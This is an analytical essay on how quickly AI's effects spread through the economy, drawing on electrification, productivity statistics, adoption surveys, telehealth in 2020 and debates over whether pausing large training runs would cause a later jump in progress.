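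Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies, including some recent ones. The average lag is 41 years, but individual lags range from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure overstates the speed of adoption because the data count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The lags also depend heavily on the date of invention. Electric cars have a lag of 37 years because the count starts with a General Motors prototype from 1973. Similarly, the lag for generative AI would look very short if counted from ChatGPT in 2022, and much longer if counted from the first neural networks in the 1950s.

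The delay before countries first use a technology has shrunk much more than the differences in how intensively they use it. By Fink and colleagues' estimates, a technology invented a century later than another has an adoption lag about two thirds shorter, but its intensity of use relative to advanced economies is only 12 percent higher. Developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates adoption lag from intensity of use in data on 25 technologies. A late arrival shifts a country's adoption curve to the right, while sectoral distortions and barriers to adoption can shift it down, so that the country uses less of the technology even after it has arrived.

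AI seems to be repeating this pattern. In much of the world, anyone with an internet connection can try a chatbot almost as soon as it is released. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Electric motors on steam-age shafts

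The classic study of the later delays is by the economic historian Paul David, who used the spread of electric motors in factories to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the change on the factory floor, and *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) connects it to productivity across American industry.

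Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At the turn of the century, steam engines still provided around 80 percent of the power capacity for driving machines. Electric motors passed 50 percent only around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running, and a single breakdown could stop the whole factory.

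The first factories to go electric mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else in place. In some textile mills one motor drove more than 1,000 looms through the old shafts and belts. In a large factory this could cost more than steam, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and electricity was expensive. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could remove the shafts only when every machine had its own motor.

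Most of the benefit came from redesigning factories once the heavy overhead shafts were gone. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them. One department could change its layout without shutting down the others. These changes saved labour and floor space as well as energy.

David and Wright give several reasons for the long delay. Old factories still worked, so tearing them down was rarely profitable. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because political changes let utilities build large regional networks. In the 1920s, investment was strong and firms had the chance to build new factories around electric motors. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, had grown by less than 1 percent a year over the previous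 three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Electricity was only part of the cause of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other, since an electrified factory with a fast flow of materials had more use for reliable, experienced staff. The episode shows that a technology's effects can arrive four decades after its first use. It is poor evidence that 40 years is the normal delay, because the surge might well have come at another time with a different labour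 market or cheaper power.

### Why productivity can dip before it rises

Part of the delay before output changes may exist only in the statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that official figures understate productivity growth in the early years of a major technology and overstate it later.

Economists usually calculate growth in total factor productivity as whatever growth in output remains after accounting for labour and capital:

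growth in productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

The productivity calculation goes wrong when a firm invests in something the statistics don't count, such as a new way of working. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the firm's procedures around AI, and output falls to $9 million. The next year, all 100 return to normal work using the new procedures and produce $11 million. Measured output per worker falls by 10 percent and then rises by 22 percent. If the statistics counted the redesign as $1 million of output, there would be no fall, and the later rise would be 10 percent.

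Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate the size of these hidden investments. If an extra dollar of computer equipment goes with much more than a dollar of extra market value, they attribute part of the difference to the training and redesign that came with the equipment. Counting the hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software, they estimate that US productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. A later abstract of theirs puts the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. They also found a small but growing effect from AI, though their data end long before most firms had heard of language models.

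Stock prices can be misleading about a technology that investors are excited about. If investors overpay for shares in companies that buy AI chips, the method will indicate valuable new procedures that don't exist. A company's shares may also be expensive because it has few competitors.

A dip in productivity isn't evidence that a rise will follow, either. The 2018 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues discusses the rival explanation that the promise of recent technology is unfounded. A firm that wastes a year on useless software also loses output, so early productivity figures look the same whether or not the investment will pay off.

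### The case for a slow pace

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the economic record in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything without escaping human control.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily bring faster effects. They expect the limits to be tightest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when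 hospitals used it. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to test new tools slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as their median expectation and give no probabilities. Their essay aims to state a worldview, not to answer every objection, so it is better read as a forecast than as a proof.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the main claim but put more weight on rapid technical progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

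The newer essay also treats the lag as something people can shorten. In its main example, an optimist predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the sceptic should go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. On this view, a historical average such as 45 years reflects how institutions behaved, and different institutions could shorten the lag.

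### The case that AI will install itself

The opposing view is that the history of earlier technologies is a bad guide to how quickly AI will spread. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to buy equipment and eventually a new building, whereas AI is software that runs on computers people already own. An AI system may also be able to do much of the work of integrating itself into a firm.

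The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), where he dismissed diffusion lag as "cope", a comforting excuse. Firms routinely hire and integrate new people. Patel argued that an AI as capable as a skilled employee should be even easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. He concluded that firms were getting little value from AI outside programming because the models couldn't yet do the work.

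Patel predicted fast adoption for later systems that have important abilities he thought the models of 2025 lacked. He would therefore say that the use gap for the 2025 models was small. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel in a February 2026 interview that he expected AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly, since even an eager company needs its lawyers and security staff to approve a new tool.

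The comparison with hiring is imperfect because existing procedures, contracts and laws were designed for human workers. If a new employee makes a serious mistake, everyone roughly knows who is responsible, and her manager has years of experience judging people like her. A firm that takes on 500 copies of an AI lacks both advantages, and the copies may all make the same mistake on the same day. But firms already delegate work to outside companies whose staff they never meet, and they may be able to adapt some of those arrangements for AI.

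### What the adoption figures measure

AI has spread very quickly, measured by how many people have tried it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, and that adoption has been faster than for the personal computer. That comparison somewhat favors AI, because people had to buy personal computers, while chatbots are often free and run on devices people already had.

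Figures for the workplace are lower. A quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

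| Figure | What it says about the four delays |
|---|---|
| 700 million weekly users (Bengio and colleagues) | First use is over in most places; majority use is well advanced in some countries |
| 25% of US businesses (Census Bureau) | Most businesses have not reached first use |
| 53% of US employees, at least a few times a year (Gallup) | Majority use has just arrived, by a very low standard |
| 16% of US employees, daily (Gallup) | Intensive use is still uncommon |
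| 37% of companies, any effect on profit (McKinsey) | A rough sign of whether output has changed |

These measures are all imperfect. A business counts as a user in the Census figure whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. Daily use isn't necessarily intensive, since someone who has a chatbot correct one email every morning is a daily user. Profit is also a poor measure of output. If every law firm in a city halves its drafting time for contracts and competition forces them to cut their fees, output per hour rises but profit may not. Benefits may also have grown at the companies that already had some, which wouldn't change the flat 37 percent.

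The surveys can't be combined by subtracting one figure from the other either. In McKinsey's survey, a larger share of companies report an effect on profit than use AI at all in the Census Bureau's, so the two surveys must cover different kinds of company.

With those reservations, the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the later delays and their opponents on the earlier ones. Individuals took up AI very quickly, but fewer than a third of the Americans who use it at work do so every day, and the share of companies where it affects profit isn't growing. The figures are also evidence against a simple version of Patel's argument, in which models' lack of ability is the only thing holding firms back. The length of task that models can finish rose from about five hours to about a working week during 2026, so on that view business use should have accelerated sharply, but it rose gradually.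 This is weak evidence, because firms have had only months to react and the models do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues see a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

The Census figure is a weak guide to future adoption because S-curves with different ceilings can fit the same current level and growth rate. Suppose that business use is at 25 percent and rising by 5 percentage points a year (an invented rate). If every business will eventually use AI, r in the S-curve formula is 0.05 / (0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.27, and use will reach 75 percent in about eight years. If only half of businesses will ever use AI, adoption is already at its fastest and will slow from now on.

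### A backlog or a building job

A hospital might take eight years to make full use of an AI system for reading scans. The delay might be due to a licensing rule that forbade full use, even though the AI could have done the job on the first day. Or the hospital might need that time to link its records, retrain its radiologists and settle who is responsible when the AI misses a tumour. In that case, the service patients needed would not exist until the hospital had finished this work.

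Calling such a lag an overhang suggests that value already exists and a barrier is holding it back. But Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind the work of building what adoption requires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do too, since the hidden investments they describe are the procedures and skills that firms have to build.

The delay with electric motors came mostly from the work of building factories suited to them. A manufacturer who received a free motor in 1890 would probably have attached it to the old shafts, since few people had yet imagined a factory without shafts. Barriers such as expensive power also contributed, and removing them helped. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that some of AI's value is simply being held back, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI.

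The harder disagreement is over who does the building. Patel's argument implies that AI will do much of it, so the lag should shrink as models improve. An AI agent can already write the software that connects two databases, and could probably draft a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon. But a better model can't speed up some other parts of the job. If regulators want to know whether patients are alive five years after treatment, the trial takes five years, unless they accept other evidence.

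Comparing start-ups with established firms can help tell these explanations apart. A start-up has no old procedures to replace, but it faces the same laws as its competitors and can buy the same models. If start-ups built around AI pull far ahead of established firms, reorganisation was probably the main obstacle, as it was for owners of steam-age factories. If both gain little from AI in law and medicine but more in less regulated fields, the rules are the more likely cause. If start-ups gain little even where they are free to use AI, the models probably can't do the work yet and have much less unused ability than the word "overhang" suggests.

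## When a gap closes fast enough to cause a jump

The pace of change depends on both the size of the gap and how quickly it closes, so neither is enough for a forecast on its own. People who expect AI to cause a sudden change often point to the size of an overhang, while people who expect a gradual one point to how slowly earlier technologies spread.

Take an effect that normally grows by an amount g each year, such as the length of task that people give to AI. Let S be the gap between the effect and its limit, in the same units, and let T be the closing time in years. During those T years, the effect has to rise by S to catch up, and by a further gT because the limit keeps rising. Dividing the total by T gives:

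yearly growth while the gap closes = g + S/T

Suppose the gap is worth two years of ordinary progress, so that S = 2g. If it closes in three months, growth is g + 2g/0.25 = 9g, or nine times the usual pace. If it takes ten years, growth is only 1.2 times the usual pace, which few people would notice.

The formula works only on a scale where ordinary growth is steady, such as the number of doublings. On that scale, S/g equals the lag, so the pace while the gap closes is 1 + lag/T times the usual pace. If a 12-month lag closes in a year, the pace doubles for that year. Growth then falls back to g, so extrapolating from the fast period would greatly overestimate later growth.

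AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a sudden advance by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. It calls an advance of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Closing a two-year gap overnight would fall short of moderate, but two years is a lot of progress in AI. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in two years.

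### The slowest input sets the closing time

Removing one barrier may not be enough to cause a jump, because most effects need several inputs. If the inputs can all start improving at the same time, the slowest one determines T.

Suppose a city council starts using AI to check planning applications (the times here are invented). Installing the software takes a month, training the staff takes six months, and changing a law that requires a human inspection takes three years. If these steps run at the same time, the closing time for decisions on applications is three years, however good the software is. Finished houses also need builders, and if training enough of them takes eight years, the closing time for houses is eight years. With a gap worth two years of progress, the council would decide applications at 1.7 times the usual pace, and the city would gain houses at 1.25 times the usual pace.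 If each step had to wait for the one before, the closing time would be the sum of the times instead of the longest.

A gap can close very quickly if the slow inputs are already in place for other reasons. Second Thoughts gives the World Wide Web as an example. By the 1990s, many homes and offices had computers, and many of those computers had modems. The modems used a telephone network that had taken decades to build and already covered the world. Most people still lacked an easy-to-use program. According to Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, web browsers existed as early as 1990, but most people discovered the internet only after Netscape Navigator appeared in 1994.

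### Progress that waits behind a threshold

In some older cases, one missing input held back years of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The project went looking for sudden advances, so ten in 37 isn't a fair estimate of how often they happen. Grace also warns that the data are patchy and the methods involve many judgements.

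The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is the clearest example of a gap closing. Ships held the record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane reached about 30 miles an hour in 1903. Grace estimates that it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range. Aeroplanes took another 16 years to gain that range, so the progress in speed showed up in the record all at once.

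Someone watching the trends could have predicted the next such jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to beat the aeroplanes' record by a huge margin, as long as rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes. When the Soviet Union tested one in 1957, the minimum time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

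Whether there is a jump also depends on the effect being measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. That was much faster than a ship, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. A jump in capability can also have little effect. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, but its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years.

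Thresholds can produce sudden effects even without a gap. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a LessWrong post, imagines an AI that gains one IQ point a day. Even at this steady pace, it would go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably doing so in a fairly short period. No capability goes unused in this example, so finding no overhang wouldn't rule out a jump.

For ordinary work, such thresholds seem uncommon. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* describes a study of thousands of real tasks, which found that AI was improving quickly but more smoothly than expected from METR's results. Those results had suggested that models could go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. However, an average over thousands of tasks is weak evidence about any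 single dangerous ability.

### Closing times for six kinds of gap

The gap could close much faster under some meanings of "overhang" than under others. To make the rows comparable, the last column below assumes that each gap is worth two years of progress. The closing times are rough guesses based on the evidence that follows.

| How the gap closes | Barrier | Who can remove it | Closing time | Pace (multiple of usual) |
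|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a finished model onto more machines | Other work on the chips | The developer, or anyone with the model and enough chips | 1 week | 105 |
| Using a better tool or prompt | Nobody has found or built it | Any skilled user | 1 month | 25 |
| Releasing a withheld model | The developer's decision | The developer | 2 months | 13 |
| Running a larger training run | Money, chips or a legal limit | A few developers, or a government | 6 months | 5 |
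| Changing users' habits | Lack of knowledge or trust | Users and their employers | 2 years | 2 |
| Reorganising firms | Procedures, contracts and laws | Managers and regulators | 10 years | 1.2 |

Copying is fast because every copy is ready to work as soon as it starts. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that starting millions of copies of a model costs much less than training millions of employees. The cluster that trained a model could run many thousands of copies of it within days if the developer stopped the cluster's other work. If every chip is busy with work that nobody will give up, additional copies have to wait for new chips. According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a company with a constant share of the chips and no better software would need about 23 months to run ten times as many copies.

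A better prompt or tool can take effect almost as quickly. The sevenfold rise in time horizon that AISI got from a larger token budget is 2.8 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a rate measured on different tasks, that equals about ten months of progress, and a tester with enough money could get it the same day. Other people get an improvement once someone builds it into a product they already use. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* gives Apple's iOS 18 as a comparison. Half of eligible iPhones were running it within about five weeks, but reaching 70 percent took about five months.

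For withheld models, the best evidence is how fast customers move to a new model after its release. Epoch AI looked at OpenRouter, a service through which programmers pay to use many companies' models. Nearly all the paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months, partly because programmers can switch existing software to a new model almost at once. The pattern was less clear for Google, where an older Gemini model fell from all of the Gemini use to less than half within about a month of its successors' release but remained the most used.

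But most people don't pay, and free users often get weaker models or tight limits on the best ones. Based on user numbers collected by Epoch AI, the share of ChatGPT users who paid fell from about 5.5 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in April 2025. A release can therefore close the gap for paying programmers within two months and leave it open for most of the public.

A larger training run takes months even when the chips are ready, and years if the developer has to build data centres first. People disagree about how much of the lost progress developers would make up after a pause.

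Habits change more slowly, though employers can speed this up. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to government records of their pay and hours. Chatbots were used by 41 percent of workers whose employers took no steps on AI, and by 93 percent of those whose employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and offered training. Some of the difference is probably because employers do more to support AI where it is more useful.

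Trying a chatbot is also different from relying on it. Epoch AI cites a Gallup poll in which the share of people who use AI at least a few times a week rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 19 percent in June 2025. Pew found almost no change between 2022 and 2024 in how often people said they interacted with AI.

Firms are slowest, as the four decades between the first factory motors and the productivity surge of the 1920s suggest. Households weren't much quicker. By Epoch AI's figures, electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American homes, and telephones took about six. AI subscriptions are spreading much faster. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to payments data from Ramp, a corporate card company, and projected that about 80 percent of American businesses will pay for AI by 2028. However, Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters, and a firm can buy a subscription quickly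 without reorganising anything.

In some fields, AI has to be used before it can become more capable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers need field trials to gather data for the next version of the software. Progress therefore can't go much faster than each round of deployment. Lifting a legal limit would let the cars collect data sooner, but it wouldn't put already finished software on the road.

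### ChatGPT and its slower effects

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is the best-known case of a use gap closing quickly. OpenAI (2022) made it by fine-tuning a model that had finished training early that year, with almost the same methods it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions. The main differences were that people could use ChatGPT in a conversation, on a simple web page, for free.

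According to a press account that Willison quotes, some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days and 100 million in about two months. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* notes that GPT-3, which had been available since 2020, took about two years to reach a million.

Some of ChatGPT's ability was new. OpenAI's announcement compares its answer with InstructGPT's on a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described him as very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's included the fact that he died in 1506. But slightly better answers can't explain a rise of this size in the number of users. Most of the rise must have come from the interface, the price and the publicity. The slow inputs were already in place, since anyone with a browser could start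 at once.

ChatGPT use then kept growing much faster than the history of earlier technologies would suggest. Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier household technologies that a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of Americans and about 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Counting weekly users, ChatGPT passed 10 percent in just under two years and 30 percent about six months later. That is six to eight years sooner than the extrapolation, though Epoch AI is comparing individuals who use a website with households that own an appliance.

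Effects on pay and employment were much slower to appear. Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after chatbots launched. Two years after the launch, they could rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 percent in either direction, and they found no effect on hours. They found none even among people who used chatbots daily or saved more than an hour on the days they used them.

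They did find that the work itself was changing. Some employees had new tasks, such as checking a chatbot's legal claims or writing rules for its use. Most people who saved time spent it on other parts of their job, and chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have moved to a new occupation. We would expect this from the bottleneck condition, since trying ChatGPT needed only a browser, whereas a pay rise may need a new job description, a promotion or a different employer.

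The study is a limited test of economic effects. Output could rise while wages stay the same if employers keep the whole gain. Comparing a firm's chatbot users with its non-users won't reveal a benefit they share equally, although Humlum and Vestergaard also compared whole workplaces and found no effect. Their records end in December 2024, before agents could do long tasks.

More recent American data do show a change, but a gradual one. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The shortfall had grown from 15 percent in July 2025, or by about 0.4 percentage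 points a month, which is roughly its average pace since ChatGPT's launch.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The shortfall shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms' adoption of AI didn't cause similar falls in Denmark. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, employers have been cutting back on hiring young people for more than three years, while ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months.

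### Doctors' appointments by video in 2020

Telehealth, which includes medical appointments by video or telephone, is an example of a legal barrier being removed. Medicare, the American government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, had covered some of these appointments since 2001. In 2016 only 0.3 percent of people in traditional Medicare used them, according to KFF's *Medicare and Telehealth*. To be covered, most patients had to live in a rural area with too few doctors and travel to a clinic or hospital to take the call.

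In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the US government let Medicare patients anywhere in the country have appointments from home. It allowed ordinary apps such as FaceTime, accepted telephone calls for some services and paid doctors the same as for an in-person visit. *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), from the health department's planning office (ASPE), gives weekly figures for primary care.

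| Week ending | All visits | Telehealth visits | Telehealth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 4,933,228 | 6,673 | 0.1% |
| 25 March | 2,355,186 | 359,025 | 15.2% |
| 8 April | 2,504,958 | 1,051,587 | 42.0% |
| 15 April | 2,580,353 | 1,183,961 | 45.9% |
| 3 June | 3,509,689 | 698,812 | 19.9% |

Telehealth's share of visits rose from almost nothing to nearly half in five weeks, after 19 years of very little use. Growth was fastest in the second, third and fourth weeks and then slowed sharply, much as you would expect from a backlog. But the percentages exaggerate the change, because total visits fell by almost half as people stayed at home. Telehealth visits in mid-April equaled 24 percent of total visits in early March.

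The rules and the need for telehealth changed within the same few weeks, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. Differences between places suggest that something else mattered too. The same federal rules applied everywhere, but in April telehealth's share was 70 percent in Massachusetts and 22 percent in Nebraska. Detroit and San Francisco both reached about 60 percent, although Detroit's rate of COVID-19 hospitalisation among Medicare patients was 16 times San Francisco's. ASPE suggests that some doctors were readier for telehealth than others, and fast internet is less common in rural areas.

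Much of the increase didn't last. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the share of people who had at least one telehealth appointment in a year, among those who received a service that telehealth could have provided. That share fell from 48 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2021, 29 percent in 2022, 25 percent in 2023 and 23 percent by 2025.

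Telehealth use fell even though the old rules did not return. Congress has kept extending the relaxed ones, most recently through December 2027, according to Health Capital Topics' *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists*. Patients and doctors seem to have preferred meeting in person for many appointments once it was safe again. Across patients of all ages, telehealth has made up about 6 to 7 percent of primary care appointments since mid-2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth plateaus in primary care*.

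Someone who estimated the telehealth overhang in 2019 by counting the appointments that could take place remotely might have got the peak about right. The lasting change was much smaller, because people don't want to do everything remotely that they can. In the formula, S should therefore include only the part of the gap that people will want to close. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by counting every task a model could do as one that people are about to give it.

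### When a few actors are enough

The evidence on firms and pay supports people who expect gradual change, but most of it is about averages. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a gap worth two years of progress. One closes it in a month, and the rest take ten years. During that month the first organisation moves at 25 times the usual pace, but the average across all 1,000 rises only from 1.20 to 1.22 times, a difference no survey of businesses would pick up.

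When a single actor can cause an effect, the closing time that matters is how long the fastest actor takes to close the gap. One aeroplane was enough to break the Atlantic record, and one group of criminals with a better scaffold for their AI model might be enough to break into a bank. But one ordinary firm can't make national productivity jump.

AI developers are the most important case, because they can use their own models to build better ones. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts noted that, except for cybersecurity work, only Anthropic's engineers could use the company's best model, Mythos. A developer's staff can use a new model without waiting for millions of people to change their habits, and the developer has a strong reason to reorganise its work around the model. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption by businesses such as grocery chains will do very little to delay the next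 model.

Developers also have bottlenecks. Experiments need chips, and some take weeks to run however quickly an AI can design them. Even if a developer closes every gap in how its staff use AI, computing power may still determine T. A developer's quick access to its own model therefore doesn't guarantee a jump, although a wide gap can still do harm when adoption elsewhere is slow.

### What to measure

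Researchers could test these claims much more directly by estimating S and T before a barrier falls and checking the estimates afterwards. They will have an opportunity if Anthropic ends its pause in releasing new advanced models. Before the release, outside testers could measure the gap by comparing the withheld model with the best public one. Afterwards, they could record how long customers took to switch, what work they gave the new model and how much of it succeeded. If customers' output rose within months by most of the measured gap, that would be strong evidence that such gaps can cause jumps. If they switched within two months but their output barely changed for two years, some other input must have been the bottleneck.

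Giving people access at different times would help even more. A company could give a new model to a random half of its business customers three months early. Comparing the two halves would separate the model's effect from everything else that changed in those months, which can't be done for telehealth in March 2020.

Data on AI use also need to be linked to data on results. Humlum and Vestergaard recommend combining surveys with administrative records, because records miss changes inside workplaces and surveys may exaggerate AI's reach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main employment figures every month, so a sudden change should show up much sooner than in an annual survey.

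Monthly averages would still not show a jump inside one company. To detect one, outsiders would need AI developers to report how much their research speeds up after staff get each new model, and how much computing the research uses. An outside auditor could compare how long similar projects took before and after staff got the model. Without such figures, a developer could close a large gap internally, and outsiders might find out only when it released the results.

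## Whether a pause in training leads to faster progress afterwards

Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to ban the largest training runs for several years. Others who share the worry think a ban would backfire by building up a training compute overhang. Suppose every government forbids training runs above a certain size for five years. Chips keep improving because people still want them for video games and for running existing models. Researchers keep finding better training methods in experiments small enough to be legal. When the ban ends, developers can train a model far larger and better designed than any before it, and they might make five years of progress within months.

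From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy four times as much after a five-year pause and 16 times as much after ten years. Better methods would add to this gain.

The critics worry about how fast AI would improve after a ban, not how capable it would become, since even complete catch-up would only put developers back on the old trend. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, depends on trial and error. When progress is steady, each model is only a little stronger than the last, so researchers can correct mistakes as they appear and use tested models to help check new ones. During a ban they could study only old models, and afterwards they would face a much stronger one without any intermediate models to learn from.

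### Catching up and lifting the ban

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up with the old trend and the limit either ends suddenly or can be evaded.

He compares two simplified models for the first condition. In one, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause and developers jump back to it afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a five-year pause delays everything by five years. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where. If P is the length of the pause and f is the share of the lost progress that developers recover, then:

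lasting delay = (1 − f) × P

progress made up after the pause = f × P

Suppose the pause lasts five years and developers take one year to recover whatever they can. By the growth formula for a closing gap, if they recover all the lost progress, they advance at six times the usual pace that year and there is no lasting delay. If they recover half, the pace is 3.5 times the usual one and the lasting delay is two and a half years. If they recover nothing, the pace is normal and the delay is the full five years. A critic therefore can't claim both that a pause would permanently delay AI's benefits by its full length and that developers would quickly recover all the lost progress.

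Progress is unlikely to recover fully from a pause, for several reasons. Developers learn from each training run, so Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Progress also leads to more progress, because AI tools speed up research, sales pay for more chips, and impressive models attract investors and staff. A pause weakens all of these effects. Progress could also slow later progress if a frightening new ability turned the public against AI, but Stein-Perlman thinks that on balance it helps.

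The second condition is that the ban ends suddenly, which could happen if it expires, a court strikes it down or a rival country makes a startling advance. A government could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. If it let capability grow at twice the usual pace after a five-year ban, developers would need another five years to reach the level they would have reached without the ban.

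A temporary ban may also last much longer than planned. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. An AI ban could be especially hard to lift if everyone expected capability to jump afterwards. Each extra year would enlarge the overhang and give the government more reason to keep the ban.

Evading a ban could be worse than ending it suddenly, since a developer that broke the ban after several years could use the whole overhang while its rivals obeyed. AI Impacts notes that governments can detect very large training runs more easily than small ones, and that a fixed limit gets harder to enforce as computing power becomes more plentiful. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that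 American limits would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. That would reduce the problem, but Chinese developers also do their own research.

### Technologies that stopped and started again

If pauses usually lead to catch-up, the history of technology should contain examples. A graph would show steady progress, then a flat stretch caused by something outside the field, then rapid growth back to the old trend. In 2023 a researcher looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track cost and production, and from 21 case studies in the project behind Grace's list of sudden advances.

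The closest match was the land speed record. Cars got steadily faster until 1939, when factories switched to military work for the Second World War. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the pause, but private buyers could get them easily only after 1958. Two years of very fast gains followed the 1963 record, bringing speeds almost back to the old trend before progress paused again.

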